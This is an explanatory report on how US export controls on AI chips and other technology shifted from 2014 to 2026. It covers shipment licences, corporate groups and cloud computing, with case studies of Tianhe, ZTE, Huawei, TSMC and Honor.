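# How US export controls moved from shipments to corporate groups and cloud computing, 2014 to 2026

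## How a US export licence works and what the government learns from it

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to other countries, and on who may have them there. Most US exports need no permission, but for some items, destinations and buyers, the seller must first obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

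Between 2014 and 2026 these rules became a main instrument of US policy on artificial intelligence, because large AI models need large numbers of specialised chips and US companies design most of the best ones. A licence requirement lets BIS stop a sale and obliges the seller to tell the government who is buying, how many items they want and for what purpose. Officials often have no other detailed source for this information. Its limits matter for detecting *diversion*, which means sending a controlled item to a destination or user other than the declared or permitted one.

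### What US law covers

BIS can regulate an item only if it is "subject to the EAR". *Part 734* of the EAR covers everything located in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts. That share is usually 25 percent of the value, but it is 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran, and for some products any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. This rule is important for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of them. Many items that are subject to the EAR do not need a licence.

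The regulations distinguish exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a movement from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, so the item may not travel at all. For example, a Malaysian company that sells a US server to the firm next door has made a transfer. If that firm is a prohibited buyer, the sale breaks US law, but the US government may not learn of it.

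### Four questions

In most cases, four facts determine whether an export needs a licence: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide to the regulations, adds a fifth, which is whether a party is also supporting a weapons programme in some other way, such as by financing it.

The seller normally answers the first question itself by finding the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090 and computers built around them as 4A090. The thresholds for both depend mainly on a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). Goods not on the list get the label EAR99. For most listed items, the seller then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. The AI chip rules instead name groups of countries directly, chiefly Country Group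 D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group includes China, and the AI chip rules treat Macau the same way.

The other two questions can require a licence even where the item and destination seem harmless. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to whom sellers may not send specified items without a licence. End-use controls require a licence if the supplier knows that the item will go into, for example, a missile or certain supercomputers.

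A seller who needs a licence may not have to apply for one if the transaction qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. The seller decides whether the transaction meets those conditions. When a seller uses an exception, BIS typically receives a code on a shipping record instead of an application.

BIS can also tighten the rules for a single company. In an "is informed" letter, it tells the company that it now needs a licence for particular items, destinations or customers because of a risk of diversion or prohibited use. The letter binds the company at once, without a published rule. Competitors that received no letter can keep selling, at least until BIS writes to them too or amends the regulations.

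### What the seller has to know

Much of this depends on the seller's "knowledge", which has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids the facts.

BIS explains the standard through "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. Examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining the installation that normally comes with the product, and a customer giving a freight forwarder as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must inquire and, if the answers do not explain it, must either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. A company also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going.

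The seller has no duty to check what the customer says unless there is a red flag or the rules expressly require it elsewhere. This is sensible for ordinary trade, where nobody could investigate every buyer of a pump. But it also means a smuggler can try to avoid checks by ordering through a plausible company and keeping anything odd out of the paperwork.

### How BIS decides

A licence applicant must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. BIS's *Part 748* distinguishes the purchaser, who signs the contract; any intermediate consignee, who handles delivery; the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods; and the end-user, who uses them. The end-user may be the same company as the purchaser or the ultimate consignee. Applicants must promptly report any material change in these facts, even after BIS has issued the licence.

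BIS's *Part 750* sets the timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS approves it, returns it, gives notice that it intends to refuse it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend an answer, and BIS treats silence as no objection. Disputes go through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, but several kinds of delay don't count towards it, including time spent on a pre-licence check, in which officials try to confirm that the recipient is who it says it is.

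The reviewers do not all work from the same information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's data systems did not give the other departments easy access to all the relevant information about the parties' reliability. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the finding in *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

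For some combinations of item and destination, BIS reviews applications under a *presumption of denial*, meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it has no such expectation. In January 2026 BIS moved certain exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. When a presumption of denial discourages companies from applying, BIS learns less about who wants the chips.

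A licence covers the items, uses and parties in the application, up to a stated quantity and value, and is generally valid for four years. BIS can attach conditions, such as a requirement to file reports. If the applicant lied about a material fact, the licence is void from the day it was issued.

### One order of servers

Suppose a server maker in California sells a hundred AI servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a Malaysian cloud company for a data centre in Malaysia. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore or Malaysia. The rule excludes qualifying recipients that have US headquarters or a US parent. Before that date, a seller to a Malaysian-owned company ordinarily did not apply for a licence,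 and the US government's record began at the second row of this table.

| Step | Main documents | Who holds them | Does BIS see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller applies for a licence | Application with parties, quantity, value and use | Seller and BIS | Yes |
| The servers leave the US | Electronic export filing | Seller or its agent, and the US government | Yes, BIS has access |
| The servers travel to Singapore | Commercial invoice, air waybill | Seller, carrier, distributor | Only if it asks |
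| The distributor takes delivery | Warehouse receipt | Distributor | Only if it asks |
| The distributor sells to the Malaysian company | Contract, second invoice, second waybill | Distributor, carrier, buyer | No export filing; BIS sees a reexport application if there is one |
| The servers go into the data centre | Receiving report, equipment inventory | Data centre operator | Only through an inspection or a reporting duty |
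| The buyer resells the servers or rents them out | Contract, customer accounts | Buyer and its customers | Not routinely |

The application is the most detailed document in the licensing process, but it consists largely of the seller's description of other parties. A signed statement from the buyer would help. eCFR's *§ 748.9 Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications* requires supporting documents for many applications covering China and Hong Kong and for a few kinds of weapon. For Malaysia, BIS has to request such documents case by case.

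An electronic export filing is compulsory for any shipment under a licence, and for most others worth more than $2,500. BIS's *Part 758* requires the names and addresses of the parties, a description of the goods, the quantity, the value and the legal basis for the export. Some firearms exporters must also enter the serial number of each gun, but there is no general requirement to enter serial numbers for AI hardware. The filing gives the hardware's classification number, and products that reach the AI chip thresholds under certain other headings carry the extra code ".z". An official can tell from the filing alone that a hundred servers of a certain type went to a certain company, but not whether a server found in Shenzhen was one of them.

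Once the goods are abroad, their legal treatment depends on what the distributor intended. If the servers are only passing through Singapore, they count as an export to Malaysia, under a clause of the EAR reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. If the distributor bought them for stock and found the Malaysian customer later, the second leg is a reexport and needs its own authorisation. An honest distributor will apply, and BIS will learn the new buyer's name. But there is no second export filing, because the filer must be in the United States, and BIS tells reexporters to skip that step. They can also omit the destination control statement, a notice on the US seller's invoice that, according to BIS, limits the goods to the named country and users.

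For advanced computing items, BIS counts uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag, so the California seller should find out whom the distributor is buying for. Its responsibility does not extend much further. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) states that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have knowledge of a planned diversion. The reseller itself is liable under US law, even if it is foreign. However, proving a case against it may take company records and inspections abroad, for which BIS usually needs the other government's help.

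Records are even more limited at the data centre. BIS requires companies to keep transaction records for five years, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that this requirement does not cover inventory logs. Operators in the Data Center Validated End User programme do have to keep such logs and report twice a year. For other operators, BIS can add up what sellers shipped to them over time but cannot tell how much they still have. BIS's rules on issued licences also generally allow approved end users named on the same licence to pass the goods among themselves without notifying BIS.

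BIS may not make full use of the records it can access. The two researchers found it unclear how systematically it compares licences, filings and shipping papers, and they describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology.

### Why AI chips strain the system

A server with eight leading AI chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fits on a pallet, so even a small consignment is worth smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald describe an ordinary market in which a few large distributors supply many smaller resellers around the world, and each resale takes the goods further from the last document BIS saw. Chips also differ from most controlled goods because a customer can make full use of them remotely. A company in Beijing can rent the Malaysian servers over the internet without any goods crossing a border. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security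 Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that the EAR's definition of "export" dates from a time when exports were physical shipments. BIS's opinions on cloud computing from 2009 onwards left most such rentals outside that definition.

The controls developed in four stages. Until 2018 they dealt mainly with shipments. From 2019 they focused mainly on named companies, above all the Chinese telecoms group Huawei. In October 2022 BIS turned to chokepoints, inputs that few firms can supply, such as advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Since October 2023 the controls have also depended on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters and, more recently, on who uses the chips remotely. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

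This change is a move towards *jurisdictional decoupling*, in which US legal reach depends on ownership, headquarters or technological origin instead of on where an item is. The idea was not wholly new in 2014, since US law already followed American goods abroad. But under a headquarters test, whether a seller needs a licence may also depend on where the buyer's parent company is based, so the answer can differ for two companies ordering the same server in the same Malaysian business park.

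## 2014 to 2018: licences for shipments, and the gaps for subsidiaries and cloud services

In 2014, US export rules would normally have treated those two Malaysian companies the same way, because the home country of a buyer's parent company rarely mattered.

Two positions that BIS held at the time explain much of what came later. BIS regarded renting out computing power as a service, not an export. It also held that restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its subsidiaries if they were legally separate. Both questions were older than 2014, but this report starts there because of three events that year. In August the Treasury Department tightened its own rule on subsidiaries, a change BIS did not copy until 2025. That same month, Commerce officials told Intel that it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. In November BIS confirmed its view of cloud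 computing and extended it.

### Computing power as a service

BIS set out that view in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering individual companies' questions. In the first, dated 13 January, BIS (2009) replied to a firm that had asked how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing".

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. A provider of computing capacity sends the customer none of these. The customer sends data to the provider's machines, which process it and return the results, while the hardware stays where it is. BIS therefore concluded that the service itself is not subject to the EAR. If the provider also sends the customer a program or a manual, the ordinary rules apply to that item, unless it is already public.

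If a foreign customer designs something on an American machine and downloads the design, controlled technology may cross the border. BIS held that the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the transfer. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad cannot be the exporter either. Unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent, controlled technology could leave the country without anyone qualifying as the exporter.

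BIS also told the firm that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. This limited what the government could learn later, because a provider that did not ask would have no record of nationality to hand over.

One licence exception already restricted remote use. The exception for computers, known as APP, allowed exports on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to the machines, either in person or over a network. The firm pointed out that cloud software gives each job to whichever machine is free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was using a restricted one. In 2009 BIS accepted this and did not apply the condition where users' access to individual machines could not be distinguished, which exempted much of the cloud.

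The one remaining limit concerned weapons. A US person needs a licence for any service, including cloud computing, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This rule does not bind a foreign-owned provider operating abroad.

The second opinion, of 11 January 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's own staff. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is not an exporter of its customers' data, and so makes no deemed export when a foreign network administrator sees that data. The export lawyer Clif Burns objected, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), that a person can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rules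 use the word "deemed". Burns also noted that the opinion did not settle whether customers could be liable. Burns's reading of the rule seems right, but BIS's answer stood, and it was almost the only official guidance on the subject. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), no other main US export agency had issued any.

The third opinion is the most important for AI chips. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (13 November 2014), BIS considered customers who use a program on a US server without downloading it. It found that the software was not exported in such a case, though technology might be. BIS said that government users in many countries could therefore run the encryption software in question on a US server without a licence, although a seller would need one to send it to them.

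BIS then extended its position to servers outside the United States. A company could use a licence exception to send such software abroad to a non-government operator setting up a cloud service. If a foreign government then used the software through that service, BIS would not count it as a reexport. An operator could therefore lawfully receive an American item and let someone use it who could not have received it directly. Chinese companies later relied on much the same logic to rent AI chips in third countries.

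In June 2016 BIS added a rule for companies that store their own controlled technology in the cloud. According to Latham & Watkins, sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export until the owner gives someone abroad the means to read it. The owner must not intentionally store the data in a D:5 country, but the rule does not restrict where the person renting the machine is located.

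Latham & Watkins stress that the three opinions were specific to their facts and that BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. They were reasonable when BIS wrote them, since customers in 2009 typically stored files or ran standard programs. But their conclusion did not depend on the computer's power, so it applied equally to a few rented processors and to thousands of the most advanced chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 narrows this position but does not wholly reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

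### Subsidiaries that BIS had not listed

The other gap concerned company structure. A BIS web page from February 2013 already listed the question of whether Entity List restrictions apply to a company that a listed entity partly owns. In a later version of its *Entity List FAQs*, BIS answered that subsidiaries, parents and sister companies are "legally distinct" from the listed company, so its restrictions do not automatically apply to them. The restrictions do apply to a branch or an operating division, because it is part of the listed company.

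A separate company that acted as a front, buying goods to pass to its listed parent, was probably still causing or aiding a violation. BIS encouraged sellers to take extra care with affiliates, especially by checking that the goods were not going on to the listed company. But a subsidiary that bought servers and kept them was an ordinary customer, even if the listed company owned all of it.

The Treasury Department treated ownership differently. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, which generally prohibit Americans from any dealings with a "blocked" person. Since February 2008, OFAC had also treated a company as blocked if a single blocked person owned half of it or more. According to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*, OFAC had informally advised that it would not add together smaller stakes held by different blocked persons. It reversed this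 position on 13 August 2014. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, so two stakes of 25 percent are enough.

In the table below, "listed" means on the agency's own list.

| Company | Treasury, from August 2014 | BIS, "legally distinct" standard |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of a listed company | Blocked | Restricted |
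| Wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company | Blocked | Free to buy, unless BIS lists it too |
| Company in which two listed parties own 25 percent each | Blocked | Free to buy, unless BIS lists it too |
| Company in which one listed party owns 40 percent | Not automatically blocked, but OFAC advises caution | Free to buy, unless BIS lists it too |

The difference probably comes from what each agency regulates. Treasury sanctions freeze any property in which a blocked person has an interest, and OFAC treats a half share in a company as an interest in everything the company owns. An American who trades with the company is therefore dealing in the blocked person's property. A BIS licence requirement instead applies to a transaction in which a listed party has a role, for example as purchaser or end-user. When a subsidiary buys a server for its own use, its parent has no such role. Officials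 also need "specific and articulable facts" about a party before they list it, which they may not have for a subsidiary.

BIS could have set a different standard by regulation, as it did in September 2025 when it adopted Treasury's 50 percent threshold in the Affiliates Rule, which it later suspended. The earlier standard was easier to apply, because an exporter could compare a customer's name with a published list and be reasonably sure of the answer. Tracing ownership is slow, especially when the owners are private companies.

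The burden fell mostly on BIS. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), it wrote that listed companies could create new foreign companies to get round the restrictions, and that it had often had to publish further rules naming affiliates one by one. Until BIS found an affiliate and published a rule naming it, an American supplier could sell to that affiliate without a licence, and BIS might have no application showing the sale.

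### Intel and the Tianhe supercomputers

China's Tianhe-2 topped the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, from June 2013 to June 2016. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, developed it, and it stood at the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. It ran on about 80,000 Intel chips, including ordinary Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. The accelerators do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel, much as AI chips do now.

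In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for particular supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) reports this account from Intel, which also said that it had applied for the licence and been refused. MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban* says the application covered tens of thousands of chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. The notice worked like an "is informed" letter, and the public heard of it only months later.

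BIS followed it with a public rule, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), which named NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the listings on 18 February 2015, though some accounts date the embargo to April, when the story reached the press. BIS listed the four institutions because NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were being used in "nuclear explosive activities".

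From that date, anyone sending these four institutions any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, needed a licence and could not use a licence exception. BIS reviewed applications for the Chinese institutions case by case, but set a presumption of denial for seven parties in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it added in the same rule for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. The listing therefore did not formally ban sales to the Chinese institutions, and BIS could learn from the applications about everything that American suppliers hoped to sell them.

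BIS put the rule into force without advance notice because, it said, parties that learned of their listing early might rush purchases, set up extra aliases or change their addresses. They could also use these methods after being listed. The Register said at the time that a shell company could easily buy Xeon processors on the open market and send them to China.

NUDT had planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with Intel's next generation of Xeon Phi, according to Michael Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017), but it designed its own accelerator instead, the Matrix-2000. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) carries a summary by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who attended the forum where the Chinese team presented the chip. He estimated that the replacement had taken about two years and was roughly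 as fast as the Intel chip it stood in for. The new accelerators helped raise the machine's theoretical peak from about 55 to 95 petaflops (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second). The team had hoped to finish in 2016, so the embargo may have delayed the upgrade by a year or so, though Dongarra mentions only "delays". The upgraded machine also kept 35,584 older Intel processors, which were already in Guangzhou and so weren't affected by the refusal of a licence.

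The dates only partly support the idea that the embargo led China to make its own supercomputer chips. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops on the ranking's standard test, using only domestic processors. Its designers had already installed a machine with an older chip from the same family in 2011, before the embargo, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016). An article on the technology site CDRinfo argues that the embargo led to a more concerted Chinese effort but probably did not affect TaihuLight. The Matrix-2000 is better evidence of the embargo's effect, since NUDT built it to fill a gap that the embargo had left.

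The effort has continued, and in June 2026 a Chinese computer called LineShine took first place in the TOP500 ranking. It stayed first in November with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2,200 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine is at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, which BIS added to the Entity List in 2021. Its chief designer, Yutong Lu, was director of the Guangzhou centre in 2015. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), it uses a custom Chinese processor, and its builders have not disclosed the chip's manufacturer or production process. But LineShine came only fourth on a test of the lower-precision arithmetic that AI mostly uses, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of dedicated accelerators. China's success in building scientific supercomputers therefore does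 not show that it can replace the American chips that AI developers want.

### ZTE

The Tianhe listings cut off four research institutions. The United States saw the effects of cutting off a large commercial company when it did the same to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment.

BIS added ZTE to the Entity List in March 2016 for a scheme to send controlled American goods to Iran through shell companies. In line with the "legally distinct" standard, it listed four companies separately: ZTE Corporation, two Chinese affiliates and one in Iran. The listing had little immediate effect because within weeks BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep selling to ZTE Corporation and one of the affiliates. BIS renewed the licence until the case was settled. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was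 suspended, and BIS took it off the list. The settlement also included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE kept its promises.

A denial order is more severe than an Entity List entry, which requires sellers to get a licence. The order takes away the company's export privileges and bars others from supplying it with items subject to the EAR or servicing such items for it. BIS can extend an order to related companies after giving them notice and a chance to respond.

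On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order. ZTE had told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved in the Iran scheme, but it had paid 35 of them their full bonuses. ZTE used American components throughout its products, including Qualcomm chips in many of its phones. On 9 May it announced that its main operating activities had ceased.

President Trump said a few days later that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its board and senior managers. BIS lifted the order on 13 July and replaced it with a suspended one lasting ten years.

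The order worked because ZTE could not replace its suppliers in time. ZTE needed many components every week to keep its factories running, whereas NUDT needed one type of accelerator and had two years to design it. ZTE's main American suppliers were also large, well-known companies that had a lot to lose by ignoring the order. A smaller buyer using obscure distributors might have lasted longer.

The settlement also gave BIS a new source of information, unlike anything it gets from an ordinary licence application. ZTE had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS, who would report to BIS from inside the company for ten years. BIS could demand this only because ZTE had broken the law and was close to collapse.

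### The Export Control Reform Act

All these measures rested on emergency powers. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the EAR, had expired in August 2001, and successive presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring an emergency and renewing it every year. Congress ended this arrangement with ECRA, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill.

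ECRA gave the government permanent authority to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and to list foreign persons it judges to be a threat. It also required the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need controls. It did not specify how far a listing should extend through a corporate group, so BIS could keep the "legally distinct" standard or replace it.

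The Act was narrower on services. It defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, which is close to the definition BIS used in 2009. It also lets the government control some activities of US persons even where no item moves, but only those connected with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects or foreign military intelligence services. This power could cover an American cloud company that knowingly helped a missile programme, but generally not one that rented processors to a Chinese internet company for commercial research.

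Congress did not mention cloud computing or remote access in these provisions. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would add remote access to the activities that the government can license, which suggests that its supporters do not think the 2018 text is enough. A November 2026 BIS rule nevertheless covers some remote access by requiring a licence for the chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to groups based in China.

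From 2014 to 2018, BIS learned from licence applications which items suppliers wanted to send to listed parties and controlled destinations, in what quantity and for what stated use. It did not routinely learn about unlicensed sales to unlisted subsidiaries once the goods were abroad, or about the computing power that foreign customers rented.

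## 2019 to 2021: listing Huawei and other companies by name

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. Huawei had companies in dozens of countries, and BIS had to name each one it wanted to restrict because it treated a subsidiary as legally distinct from its parent. By August 2020 it had named 152. But the listings did not stop Huawei from getting its most important components, chips that Huawei designed and a Taiwanese factory made. BIS changed the foreign direct product rule twice to cover those chips.

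### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list unless it is overruled on appeal. A department that disagrees with a decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

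The committee can list a party if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than a criminal court's, and it allows the committee to list a company for what it might do. BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing and, in the same rule, gave listed parties an explicit right to request removal. The committee's decision on such a request cannot be appealed within the agency.

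Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. For Huawei, the committee chose the strictest ordinary terms: a licence for every item subject to the EAR, a presumption of denial, and no licence exceptions.

As with the Tianhe listings, the public got no warning. ECRA exempts these rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the start date. According to the National Law Review (2019), the Huawei rule took effect at 4:15 pm on 16 May 2019, when the government put the text on public display, five days before publishing it in the Federal Register. Exporters could still ship goods that were already on a carrier heading for the port.

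### Naming a corporate group

BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) based its case against Huawei mainly on a federal indictment in New York, which accused the company of illegally supplying Iran with goods, technology and financial services from the United States. The rule also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 destinations outside the United States. BIS gave almost no separate evidence about these affiliates. It reasoned that they posed a risk "due to their relationship with Huawei", and that Huawei would otherwise use them to avoid the restrictions imposed by its own listing.

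The 68 listed affiliates included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, but also a small-loans business in Shenzhen, two training companies, and two firms in the British Virgin Islands called Proven Glory and Proven Honour. This was close to a test of group membership. It differed from a true ownership rule because a company's relationship to Huawei justified listing it but did not restrict it automatically.

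Within three months, BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 46 more Huawei affiliates in 23 destinations, including Australia and Cuba. To help exporters identify the group, it put 19 of them under Huawei's own entry, moved three affiliates already on the list there, and added an alias and several addresses. BIS based its paperwork estimate on 400 more licence applications, so it expected the additions to bring in information as well as stop sales.

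A third round of listings in August 2020 added 38 affiliates in 21 destinations, bringing the total to 152, according to International Trade Insights (2020). Twenty-two of the 38 were Huawei Cloud businesses. In the fifteen months between the parent's listing and this round, an American company could have sold servers to any of these cloud businesses that was a separate company, as long as no listed company took part in the deal or was due to receive the goods.

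BIS also allowed some trade with the companies it had named. A temporary general licence let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones working. The US Department of Commerce (2019) explained that American consumers needed time to move away from Huawei equipment. BIS extended the licence several times before ending it in August 2020, except for a narrow permission for cybersecurity research.

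### A HiSilicon chip made in Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it makes chips for other companies. For example, HiSilicon might design a phone processor in Shenzhen using American software, and TSMC might then make it in Taiwan, partly on American machines, and ship it to Huawei.

Before May 2020, TSMC ordinarily needed no US licence to sell HiSilicon a phone processor. HiSilicon was on the Entity List, but a listing restricts only items that are subject to the EAR. The processor did not come from the United States and would not normally contain enough controlled American parts to be subject to the EAR. The foreign direct product rule of the time mainly covered goods controlled for national security reasons, which an ordinary phone processor was not. TSMC could therefore deliver HiSilicon's most advanced processors without a licence, even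 though an American firm needed one to sell HiSilicon a simple component. The US Department of Commerce complained in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei was using American software to design chips and then having foreign factories make them with American equipment.

BIS closed this gap on 15 May 2020. As the Federal Register (2020) sets out, it created "footnote 1", a mark that it can attach to an entry on the Entity List, and attached it to Huawei and the 114 affiliates then listed. One part of the footnote covers designs. If HiSilicon uses specified software that is subject to the EAR to design a chip, the design itself becomes subject to the EAR. The other part covers the finished chip, and at first it required a licence if three things were true:

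1. The factory used essential equipment that was itself the product of specified US technology or software.
2. A footnote 1 company had produced or developed the design.
3. The supplier knew that the chip was going to a footnote 1 company.

The HiSilicon processor met all three conditions. The United States had jurisdiction over it because HiSilicon had designed it and TSMC made it with machines that relied on American technology.

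A single testing machine was enough to meet the equipment condition, because testing machines counted as "essential" equipment. According to Counterpoint Research, the three largest American makers of chip manufacturing equipment had a combined market share of more than 40 percent in 2019, and the three leading suppliers of chip design software were also American. TSMC could not easily have set up a production line without these American suppliers. In July 2020 TSMC said it was complying with the rule, according to Caixin Global (2020), even though Huawei was its second-largest customer.

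Under the design condition, Huawei could still buy a ready-made processor designed by another foreign company, even if it came from the same TSMC factory. Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) identified such purchases as the reason for the next change. Manufacturers had also told BIS that many chips combine designs from several companies, which made it hard to say whose design a chip was.

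BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the design condition, effective 17 August. US jurisdiction still rested on the American technology in the factory's equipment, but the rule now also depended on Huawei's part in the transaction or the product. A supplier needed a licence if it knew that a listed Huawei company was the purchaser, an intermediary or the end-user, or that the chip would go into something such a company made, bought or ordered.

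| Ordinary commercial chip made by TSMC | Before 15 May 2020 | From 15 May | From 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon designs it, Huawei receives it | No licence | Licence: US technology in the factory, plus Huawei's design | Licence: US technology in the factory, plus Huawei's role |
| Another foreign company designs it, Huawei buys it | No licence | No licence | Licence, on the same basis |
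| Another foreign company designs it, and a supplier builds it into a part that Huawei ordered | No licence | No licence | Licence, on the same basis |

After August, a Taiwanese company could need American permission to sell a chip of its own design to a customer in China, even if no American took part in the sale. This was an early and far-reaching case of the US claiming authority over a sale based on who the customer was and whether the equipment used to make the product relied on US technology.

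One industry association asked BIS to exclude older technology, such as radio chips made with processes that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. But it agreed to consider licence applications for foreign-made items case by case if the items could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level. The presumption of denial applied to the rest.

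Other companies asked how they could investigate their customers' supply chains so deeply. BIS referred them to its definition of "knowledge" and its customer guidance. The control's effectiveness therefore depended on how well a factory understood who was behind an order. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC stopped supplying a customer in October 2024 after TSMC-made chips reached Huawei.

### The sale of Honor

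Huawei announced on 17 November 2020 that it was selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Huawei (2020) blamed "a persistent unavailability of technical elements" needed for its phone business and said that it would keep no shares in Honor and have no role in running it. Because Huawei was a footnote 1 company and a new owner would not be, Honor could hope to buy chips again after the sale.

Huawei presented the sale as a rescue led by Honor's dealers and suppliers. Fortune (2020) reported that the buyer was a consortium of more than 30 companies, some backed by the Shenzhen city government. CSIS's *Huawei, HONOR, and China's Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit* describes a larger state role, reporting that two state-backed investors with close links to the city government had set up a company for the purchase seven weeks before the announcement.

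In 2021 Michael McCaul and 13 other members of the House of Representatives' China Task Force asked the Commerce Secretary to have Honor listed. They called Huawei's sale of Honor an attempt to evade export controls, according to a press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Because Honor was not listed, it could still buy most American goods months after the sale.

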